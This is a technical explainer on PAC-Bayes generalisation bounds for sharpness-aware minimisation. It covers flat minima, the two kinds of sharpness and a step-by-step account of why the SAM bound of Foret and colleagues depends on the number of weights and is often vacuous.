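# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for sharpness-aware training, and why they are often dimension-dependent and vacuous

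## Background: flat minima, sharpness-aware training and PAC-Bayes bounds

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training searches for weights at which a network makes small errors on its training examples. SAM searches for weights at which the errors also stay small when the weights shift slightly, even in the worst direction. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) and found that it reduced mistakes on new images. They justified it with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that gives an upper limit on a network's error on data outside the training set. This limit rises with the number of weights, and modern networks have millions of them, so for networks of ordinary size it is above 100%.

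### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

A network has $k$ adjustable numbers, its weights, which together form a vector $w$. Training uses a set $S$ of $n$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$, all drawn independently from one unknown source $\mathcal{D}$. A loss function $\ell(w,x,y)$ scores how badly the network with weights $w$ does on one example. The training loss is the average score on the examples at hand, and the population loss is the average over everything the source could produce:

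$$L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,x_i,y_i),\qquad L_{\mathcal D}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(w,x,y)].$$

Researchers can't compute the population loss because they don't know the data distribution $\mathcal D$, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss, $L_{\mathcal D}(w)-L_S(w)$. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) describes it as the difference between memorising and learning. A program that stored every training answer and guessed at everything else would have zero training loss, but its population loss would be the same as if it had guessed every answer.

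A generalisation bound is an upper bound on the population loss that one can compute from the training data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example of a useful guarantee, that the error is at most 0.12 with probability at least 99%. A bound is vacuous when it is at or above the largest value the loss can take. For example, an upper bound of 3 on a classifier's error rate is true but uninformative, because an error rate never exceeds 1.

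For a network that someone fixed before the data arrived, a good bound is easy to get. Each example is then an independent trial, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le L_S(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has $n=50{,}000$ examples, so with $\delta=0.01$ the square root is below 0.007. But the inequality requires $w$ to be fixed in advance, and it no longer applies when training chooses $w$ for doing well on these particular examples.

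The usual fix is the union bound. If training chooses among $M$ candidates, we require the inequality to hold for all of them at once and add up the $M$ probabilities of failure. This replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. Alquier describes the extra $\ln M$ as the penalty for learning which of the $M$ predictors is best. The bound is useful only while $\ln M$ is small compared with $n$.

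For neural networks, $\ln M$ is large. A computer that stores each of a network's $k$ weights in $b$ bits can represent $2^{bk}$ networks of a given architecture, so $\ln M = bk\ln 2$, which, as Neyshabur points out, is linear in the number of parameters. A million weights at 32 bits each give $\ln M\approx 22$ million. With 50,000 examples, the square root is about 15, but the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. Bounds based on the VC dimension, which measures how many examples a class of models can label in every possible way, do not assume finite precision. But Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that these bounds also need about as many examples as parameters before they fall below 1.

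More careful counting would not fix this approach, because a bound that holds uniformly over an architecture must also cover networks that fit the training data perfectly but generalise badly. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, deliberately produced such networks by training on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images together with a further set of randomly labelled images. The networks made no errors on the 10,000 correctly labelled images, but their test error rose as the randomly labelled set grew. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training loss must be high enough to cover these networks too.

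A bound based on parameter count also increases with network size, even when test error falls. In Neyshabur's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a layer of 32 hidden units was enough to fit the training data perfectly, and test error kept falling as the layer grew further. A useful bound therefore has to depend on properties of the particular weights found by training.

### How flatness came into it

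In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1995), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed searching for a flat minimum, which they defined as a large connected region of weight space where the training error stays small and nearly constant. They justified this with the minimum description length principle, which holds that the models that need the fewest bits to write down tend to generalise best. Weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, where a small rounding error ruins the fit.

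They quantified this with a box around the weight vector $w$. Let $\Delta w_{ij}$ be how far the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ can move, while the other weights move by their own amounts, without pushing the error above a tolerable level. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is then, up to a constant, $\sum_{i,j}-\log \Delta w_{ij}$, the negative logarithm of the box's volume. A weight whose $\Delta w_{ij}$ is a hundred times larger needs $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ fewer bits. Their algorithm minimised training error plus a multiple of this sum.

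In one test they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points, in a task where even the best possible classifier would get 9.27% of new points wrong. The error rates of the ordinary networks were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and those of the flat networks were 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. These problems were tiny, and flatness remained a minor research topic for two decades.

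Interest in flat minima returned because of a practical problem with large training batches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Large batches make better use of parallel hardware, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them do worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. All six did worse on test data when trained with the large batches. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones, although training accuracy was above 99% both times.

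Keskar and colleagues then measured how far the training loss could rise within a small box around each solution, using ten optimiser steps to search for the point of highest loss. On their scale, which divides the rise by one plus the loss and multiplies by 100, the same CIFAR-100 network scored about 13 when trained with small batches and about 422 with large ones. Across the six networks, the large-batch solutions were mostly ten to a hundred times sharper. Their explanation was that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, whereas large-batch gradients have too little noise to move the weights out of the first valley they enter.

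The correlation was striking, but the experiment varied batch size and flatness together, so it could not show that flatness caused the better test scores. Large-batch runs also make fewer weight updates over the same number of passes through the data, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes longer training as the remedy. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports the later finding that the gap in test performance between large-batch and small-batch training came from the small number of updates, and that adapting this number removed the gap completely. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) adds that several groups had offset the effect of batch size by changing the learning rate. By then, many people believed that flat minima were linked to generalisation, which gave them a reason to build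 training methods around that link.

### Two kinds of sharpness

"Sharpness" has several meanings in this literature, and two of them matter most for the theory of SAM. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in training loss over all weight changes $\epsilon$ of length at most $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L_S(w+\epsilon)-L_S(w).$$

Expected sharpness is the average rise when random noise disturbs the weights. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight, it is

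$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[L_S(w+\nu)]-L_S(w).$$

Worst-case and expected sharpness both relate to the Hessian $H$, the $k\times k$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2 L_S/\partial w_i\partial w_j$. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along $k$ perpendicular directions. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\epsilon^\top H\epsilon$. The worst change of length $\rho$ is along the most curved direction, so worst-case sharpness is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. If $\epsilon$ is instead random noise, the products of different components average to zero and each squared component averages to $\sigma^2$, so expected sharpness is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum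 of the eigenvalues.

Worst-case and expected sharpness can differ at the same minimum. Suppose a network has 100 weights, with curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other 99. The top eigenvalue, which determines worst-case sharpness, is 10, and the trace, which determines expected sharpness, is 19.9. The 99 low-curvature directions contribute about half of the expected sharpness but do not affect the worst case.

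### What SAM does

SAM works on the worst case. Foret and colleagues state its objective as

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L_S(w+\epsilon)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

The inner maximum is the highest training loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights. It equals the training loss at the weights plus the worst-case sharpness. The last term is ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights with a strength $\lambda$ that the user sets.

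Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would cost far too much, since a network's loss is a complicated function of millions of variables. SAM replaces the loss near $w$ by its linear approximation. A linear function on a ball reaches its maximum at the edge, in the direction of the gradient, and so the approximate worst change has a simple formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_S(w)}{\|\nabla L_S(w)\|_2}.$$

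One update then goes as follows. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient of its loss at $w$. Rescale that gradient to length $\rho$ and add it to the weights, which moves them uphill to $w+\hat\epsilon$. Compute a second gradient there, on the same batch. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L_S(w+\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the batch stands in for the full training set.

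SAM computes two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much compute as SGD. The update also ignores how $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $w$. A full derivative would include a term with the Hessian, which Foret and colleagues dropped to save time. When they put it back in one experiment, the test error got worse, and they could not explain why.

In practice, SAM searches for a separate worst direction on each small batch of examples, so it lowers a slightly different quantity from the one in its objective. Foret and colleagues call this quantity $m$-sharpness, which is the worst-case sharpness computed separately on batches of $m$ examples and then averaged.

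The results were worth explaining. The table gives test error rates for WideResNet-28-10, a standard image classifier with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, after 200 passes through the training data with only basic augmentation (random flips and crops).

| Data set | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |

Each figure is a mean over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.1 or ±0.2 points, so luck does not explain the differences. Computing time does not explain them either, because Foret and colleagues also trained SGD for twice as many passes and reported the better of the two results. They chose $\rho$ using a held-out tenth of the training data, which gave 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. Similar gains appeared on larger images and with other architectures, including some that earlier researchers had already tuned heavily.

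They also checked whether SAM finds flatter weights. For a related network on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. So SAM reduces both curvature and test error, but it is harder to establish whether the lower curvature causes the lower test error. Foret and colleagues turned to theory for this, and started from a PAC-Bayes theorem to prove a bound that contains the highest training loss in the neighbourhood and a term that grows with the norm of the weights.

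### The PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant and applies to any guarantee that holds with high probability up to a small error. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, and then David McAllester, added the "Bayes" part in the late 1990s. Alquier describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to any set of predictors, including continuous sets such as all real weight vectors. With this extension, the theorem applies to a probability distribution over networks rather than to a single network.

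Let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Choose a distribution $P$ over weight vectors before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples, every distribution $Q$ over weight vectors satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[L_{\mathcal D}(v)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[L_S(v)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln (n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Foret and colleagues use this form. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) proves a version with slightly different constants. The left side is the average population loss of a network whose weights are drawn from $Q$. The first term on the right is the average training loss of such a network, and the square root is the complexity term.

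$P$ is called the prior. It is a guess, fixed before seeing the training data, about where good weights will lie. McAllester stresses that the guarantee assumes no relation between $P$ and the source of the data, so a poor guess makes the bound larger but does not invalidate it. $Q$ is called the posterior, and it may depend on the training data in any way because the inequality holds for every $Q$ at once. For neural networks, $Q$ is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

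The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but their meaning here is looser. A Bayesian posterior follows from the prior and the data by a fixed formula, whereas no formula ties $Q$ to $P$ in PAC-Bayes. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) quotes the description of the prior as "an analytical device", which the training algorithm may or may not use. A network trained with plain SGD can therefore have a PAC-Bayes bound even if PAC-Bayes played no part in its training.

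The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the probability of drawing such an unlucky training set that the inequality fails. Confidence is cheap. With $n=50{,}000$ and a KL divergence of zero, the square root is 0.012 for $\delta=0.01$ and 0.016 for $\delta$ of one in a million. What matters is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ lies from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right],$$

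where $q$ and $p$ are the two probability densities. It is zero when $Q$ and $P$ coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $Q$ puts weight somewhere that $P$ rules out entirely. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Once the divergence reaches about $2n$ nats, or 100,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set, the complexity term alone is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

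A finite example shows how the divergence depends on how widely $Q$ is spread. Let $P$ be uniform over $M$ candidate networks. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, and the theorem essentially reduces to the union bound. If $Q$ is uniform over $J$ of the candidates, the divergence is only $\ln(M/J)$, because it takes less information to specify a large group than a single member. McAllester notes that the theorem can therefore beat the union bound even for countable classes, if very many models have similar training error and $Q$ covers them all.

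For the Gaussian distributions that appear in the theory of SAM, the divergence has a closed form. Let $P$ have mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$ in every direction, and let $Q$ have mean $\mu_Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ in every direction. Gaussians of this kind, with one width for all directions, are isotropic. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\left[\frac{k\sigma_Q^2+\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|_2^2}{\sigma_P^2}-k+k\ln\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2}\right].$$

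(Foret and colleagues print the letters on the left in the opposite order, but the expression is the divergence of $Q$ from $P$, as the theorem requires.)

Suppose a model with two weights is trained to $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, so that $\|w\|_2^2=1$. The prior $P$ has mean zero and standard deviation 1, and $Q$ is centred at $w$ with standard deviation 0.1. The fraction is $2\times0.01+1=1.02$, and the logarithmic term is $2\ln 100\approx 9.21$, so the divergence is $\tfrac12(1.02-2+9.21)\approx 4.12$ nats. The distance between $w$ and zero contributes only 0.5 of this. The rest arises because $Q$ is ten times narrower than $P$.

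### Why a flat minimum lowers the bound

The theorem does not mention sharpness, but a small rearrangement brings it out. Write a draw from $Q$ as $w+\nu$, trained weights plus noise, and add and subtract the training loss at $w$ itself. Neyshabur and colleagues put the bound in this form, apart from the constants:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)]\ \le\ L_S(w)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_S(w+\nu)]-L_S(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}}_{\text{complexity term}}.$$

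In the simplest case, Neyshabur and colleagues give $P$ and $Q$ the same width $\sigma$ and centre $P$ at zero. The divergence is then $\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A larger $\sigma$ lowers the divergence and raises the expected sharpness, and a smaller $\sigma$ does the opposite. They conclude that sharpness controls only one of these two terms, and that a sharpness value means little without a norm.

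The two-weight model illustrates the trade-off numerically. The prior still has standard deviation 1, and we assume $n=100$ examples, $\delta=0.05$ and zero training loss at $w$. We compare a flat minimum, where both eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0.1, with a sharp one, where both are 10. We approximate the expected sharpness by $\tfrac12\sigma_Q^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

| Noise $\sigma_Q$ | KL divergence (nats) | Complexity term | Bound at the flat minimum | Bound at the sharp minimum |
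|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.51 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.276 |
| 0.1 | 4.12 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.343 |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.220 | 0.229 | 1.120 |

The theorem holds for every $Q$ at once, so we can look at the data, try all three noise levels and keep the one with the lowest bound. At the flat minimum, the widest noise is best and gives a bound of 0.229. At the sharp minimum, the widest noise makes the bound vacuous, and the narrowest is best, with a bound of 0.276. Both minima have the same norm and training loss. The flat one gets the better guarantee because its loss stays low under a wider $Q$, which is closer to the prior.

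This is a new form of an older argument about description length. Two years before the first flat-minimum paper, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* calculated how many bits are needed to send a network with noisy weights. The sender and receiver agree on $P$ beforehand. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick precise weights from $Q$, encodes them using $P$, and also sends the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right answers. The receiver then knows the right answers and can recover $Q$ by rerunning the same training procedure. From $Q$ and the precise weights, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver gets these bits as well, they are subtracted from the message length, and the net description length of the weights is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. A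 wider $Q$ uses more random bits, so more is subtracted, but noisier weights fit the data worse and need longer corrections. In the PAC-Bayes bound, expected sharpness takes the place of the length of those corrections.

How much a real network gains from this depends on the shape of its minimum. Keskar and colleagues found that even their sharp solutions were steep in only a few directions, spanning about 5% of the whole space, and relatively flat in most others. A posterior could in principle be narrow along the steep directions and wide along the rest, so that narrowness would add to the bound's KL term only in the steep directions. An isotropic Gaussian has the same width in every direction, so a few steep directions are enough to keep it narrow in all of them.

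## How the SAM generalisation bound is proved

Foret and colleagues use isotropic Gaussians for both $P$ and $Q$ despite this drawback, which keeps the algebra short. The main text of their paper gives only an informal version of the theorem. For any $\rho>0$, with high probability over the training set and under some technical conditions on the population loss,

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\ \le\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+\epsilon)+h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

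where $h$ is a strictly increasing function that they leave unspecified at this point. Their appendix contains the full statement, Theorem 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\ \le\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+\epsilon)+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{k}}\right)^{2}\right)+4\ln\frac n\delta+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}}.$$

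The maximum is the quantity that SAM is designed to minimise, and the square root is the explicit form of $h$. The square root depends on $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$, the number of parameters $k$, the number of training examples $n$ and the probability $\delta$ of an unlucky training set. The factor $(1+\sqrt{\ln n/k})^2$ is close to 1. It is 1.007 for the running example here, a network with a million weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The term $\tilde O(1)$ usually means a constant up to logarithmic factors, but the last line of the proof shows that here it is $8\ln(6n+3k)$.

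The theorem comes with two conditions, one of them unstated. The proof needs a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, although Foret and colleagues define the loss as any non-negative function. The condition they do state is that Gaussian noise on the weights does not lower the population loss:

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le\mathbb E_{\nu\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2I)}[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)].$$

The inequality holds simultaneously for all weight vectors that meet this condition, so $w$ may be the outcome of training. But it holds for each $\rho$ separately, so trying six radii and keeping the best, as Foret and colleagues did, requires dividing $\delta$ by six. This adds only $\ln 6\approx1.8$ to $\ln(n/\delta)$.

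### The starting point

Most of the argument comes from Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi's *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019). They asked how far one can move each layer of a trained network back towards its initial weights before the training error rises, and they proved a PAC-Bayes bound with a separate noise level for each layer and a prior centred at the initial weights. If we treat the whole network as a single layer, leave the trained weights where they are and set the initial weights to zero, the main term of their bound becomes the one that Foret and colleagues obtain.

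Both proofs begin with the PAC-Bayes inequality of the previous section, which is already a weakened form of a sharper result. Let $a$ be the average training error of a network drawn from $Q$ and $b$ its average population error. The sharper result is

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. Since $2(a-b)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)$, the familiar square root follows. As *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* points out, this loses a good deal when the training error is near zero. If $a=0$ and the right-hand side is 0.1, the sharper result gives $b\le1-e^{-0.1}\approx0.095$, while the square root gives 0.224.

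Before using the inequality, Foret and colleagues get rid of an easy case. Because the loss never exceeds 1, the theorem is trivially true whenever its right-hand side is above 1. The square root is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(1+\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2)}{4n}},$$

which exceeds 1 when $\|w\|_2^2>\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$. From here on they can therefore assume that $\|w\|_2^2$ is at most this threshold. (For a network with many more weights than training examples, the easy case is the usual one.) The assumption matters later because it limits how wide a prior the proof has to consider.

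Now come the two distributions. The posterior $Q$ is a Gaussian centred at the trained weights $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The prior $P$ is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma_P$ in every direction. The general formula for the divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\left[\frac{k\sigma^2+\|w\|_2^2}{\sigma_P^2}-k+k\ln\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

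### Choosing the width of the prior without looking at the data

A wider prior makes the fraction smaller and the logarithm larger. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_P^2$ to zero gives the best compromise,

$$\sigma_P^{*2}=\sigma^2+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k}.$$

This is the average squared size of a weight drawn from $Q$, so the best prior is the one whose weights have the same typical size as those of the posterior. At this width the fraction equals $k$ and cancels the $-k$, which leaves

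$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac k2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the two-weight model of the previous section, with $\|w\|_2^2=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the best prior variance is $0.01+0.5=0.51$. The divergence is then 3.93 nats, compared with 4.12 for the prior of variance 1.

However, $\sigma_P^*$ depends on $w$, which depends on the training data, and the PAC-Bayes theorem requires a prior chosen before seeing that data. If one could choose $P$ after training, one could set $P=Q$. The divergence would then be zero for every network, including one that had memorised random labels, and the bound would imply a small generalisation gap for networks whose gap is large. *Fisher SAM* (2022), which describes a variant of SAM that uses an ellipsoid instead of a ball, has the same problem, because the prior that minimises the divergence is $Q$ itself, and choosing it would violate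 the theorem's condition.

A rough guess at the width, made before training, is not good enough either. If the guessed variance is twice the best one, the divergence formula gives an excess of $\frac k2(\ln2-\frac12)\approx0.097k$ nats. In the running example that is about 97,000 nats, and 100,000 are enough to make the bound vacuous.

The way out is to prepare many priors beforehand. Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, had used this device for networks with two hidden units and one or two hundred training examples, and *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* took it over for much larger ones. In the SAM proof the admissible prior variances form a geometric grid,

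$$\sigma_P^2\in\left\{c\,e^{(1-j)/k}:\ j=1,2,3,\dots\right\},\qquad c=\sigma^2\left(1+e^{4n/k}\right).$$

The PAC-Bayes inequality for the prior with index $j$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta_j$. Foret and colleagues set $\delta_j=6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. Since $\sum_j 1/j^2=\pi^2/6$, the $\delta_j$ sum to $\delta$, and by the union bound all the inequalities hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. One can therefore choose the inequality with the most suitable prior after seeing the trained weights.

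This freedom has two costs. One arises because the best variance usually falls between two grid points. Neighbouring points differ by a factor of $e^{1/k}$, so there is always a grid value between $\sigma_P^{*2}$ and $e^{1/k}\sigma_P^{*2}$. (Removing the easy case ensures that $\sigma_P^{*2}$ does not lie above the top of the grid.) At this value the fraction in the divergence is at most $k$, and the term $k\ln(\sigma_P^2/\sigma^2)$ is at most 1 larger than at the optimum. Therefore

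$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\frac12\left[1+k\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

at most half a nat above the best possible divergence. The spacing explains this low cost. An error in the logarithm of the variance counts $k$ times over, once for each weight, and a spacing of $1/k$ compensates for that exactly.

The other cost comes from the smaller failure probability, which replaces $\ln(n/\delta)$ by

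$$\ln\frac n{\delta_j}=\ln\frac n\delta+\ln\frac{\pi^2j^2}{6}\ \le\ \ln\frac n\delta+2\ln(6n+3k).$$

The last step holds because the required index $j$ is at most $1+k\ln2+4n$. In the running example, the proof may therefore need close to 900,000 priors, but the extra term grows only with the logarithm of that number. It is 30 nats, far less than the 97,000 nats that a wrong guess could add. For small models, the extra term outweighs the saving. With two weights and 100 examples, it is 12.8 nats, three times the whole divergence, and a fixed prior of variance 1 gives a better bound.

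### The bound for a network with noisy weights

Putting the divergence and the new logarithm into the PAC-Bayes inequality gives equation 13 of Foret and colleagues. With $\nu$ for Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight,

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)]\le\mathbb E_\nu[L_S(w+\nu)]+\sqrt{\frac{\frac k4\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right)+\frac14+\ln\frac n\delta+2\ln(6n+3k)}{n-1}}.$$

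The quarter in front of $k$ is the product of the $\frac12$ in the divergence and the $\frac12$ in the PAC-Bayes inequality. Strictly, the second $\frac12$ should also multiply the last two logarithms, but equation 13 omits it there. The bound is still valid, and for a large network the difference is negligible compared with the term in $k$.

Equation 13 bounds the average population loss of a randomly perturbed network by its average training loss, so lower expected sharpness lowers the bound. The proof has not yet assumed anything about the effect of noise or used the maximum loss that SAM minimises. Introducing that maximum can only make the bound larger.

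### From average noise to the worst point in a ball

Getting from the average to a maximum over a ball requires knowing how far the noise moves the weights. The squared length $\|\nu\|_2^2$ is a sum of $k$ independent squared Gaussians, so $\|\nu\|_2^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $k$. A typical noise vector therefore has length about $\sigma\sqrt k$, and when $k$ is large the length hardly varies from draw to draw.

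Laurent and Massart, in *Estimation of a Quadratic Functional*, give a precise limit on that variation. For every $t>0$,

$$\Pr\!\left(\|\nu\|_2^2\ge k\sigma^2+2\sigma^2\sqrt{kt}+2t\sigma^2\right)\le e^{-t}.$$

The tail bound for a sum of $k$ independent squared standard Gaussians follows from a bound on the exponential moments of one. If $Y$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $0<u<\frac12$, then $\ln\mathbb E[e^{u(Y^2-1)}]\le u^2/(1-2u)$. Because the variables are independent, $k$ of these bounds can be added to bound the same quantity for the sum, and the Chernoff bound then gives a tail probability.

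Foret and colleagues take $t=\ln\sqrt n$, so that the probability on the right is $1/\sqrt n$. With at least the remaining probability, $1-1/\sqrt n$,

$$\|\nu\|_2^2\le\sigma^2\left(k+2\sqrt{k\ln\sqrt n}+2\ln\sqrt n\right)\le\sigma^2k\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}k}\right)^{2}.$$

The noise stays inside the ball of radius $\rho$ if the right-hand side equals $\rho^2$, and this fixes the noise level:

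$$\sigma=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt k+\sqrt{\ln n}}\approx\frac\rho{\sqrt k}.$$

In the running example, with $\rho=0.05$, each weight receives noise of standard deviation about 0.00005, a thousandth of $\rho$. The full noise vector usually has a length just below $\rho$, and it falls outside the ball with probability at most 0.0045.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) adapts the SAM proof to models that combine scientific equations with a neural network, and makes the choice of noise level slightly more flexible. It sets the noise level to $\rho/(\sqrt k+s)$, where $s\ge0$ is a free parameter, so the noise leaves the ball with probability at most $e^{-s^2/2}$. Setting $s=\sqrt{\ln n}$ recovers the SAM values.

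The average training loss now splits into two parts. When the noise lies inside the ball, the loss is at most the highest loss there. When the noise lies outside, the loss is at most 1, and this is where the proof relies on a loss between 0 and 1. Together,

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_S(w+\nu)]\le\left(1-\frac1{\sqrt n}\right)\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+\epsilon)+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The random noise nearly always lands close to the surface of the ball. The proof replaces the average loss over those points with the loss at the worst point, which introduces SAM's objective into the theorem.

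Substituting the value of $\sigma$ also changes the logarithm in equation 13. The product $k\sigma^2$ is almost $\rho^2$, so $\|w\|_2^2/(k\sigma^2)$ becomes $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$ times the correction factor, while the $k$ in front of the logarithm stays. At this stage the bound is

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)]\le\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+\epsilon)+\frac1{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\frac k4\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}k}\right)^{2}\right)+\frac14+\ln\frac n\delta+2\ln(6n+3k)}{n-1}}.$$

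Theorem 2 has $k$ where this bound has $k/4$. Foret and colleagues want a single square root, so they multiply the terms under it by four and drop the separate $1/\sqrt n$ and the constant $\frac14$. The bound remains valid because doubling the root adds more than dropping these terms removes. But it becomes looser, since the change doubles the complexity term to remove a term of only 0.0045 in the running example. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026), which extends the theorem to training sets with some wrong labels, keeps the separate $1/\sqrt n$ and therefore the smaller constant.

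### Back to the network without noise

The left side still refers to a network with random noise on its weights, and nobody deploys such a network. No inequality leads from there to $w$ in general. Foret and colleagues therefore assume that

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)],$$

and with this Theorem 2 follows at once. They expect the assumption to hold in practice for the final weights, though not for every $w$. The idea is plausible for weights that a long optimisation has tuned, since random changes to a well-tuned system seldom improve it. Chatterji and colleagues had used a similar assumption and called it a conjecture. Theirs is that, for realistic data and the usual training algorithms, test error does not improve when one moves the trained weights part of the way back to their initial values and then adds Gaussian noise. Their main theorem, like equation 13,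 is about the perturbed network, and only a corollary applies the conjecture.

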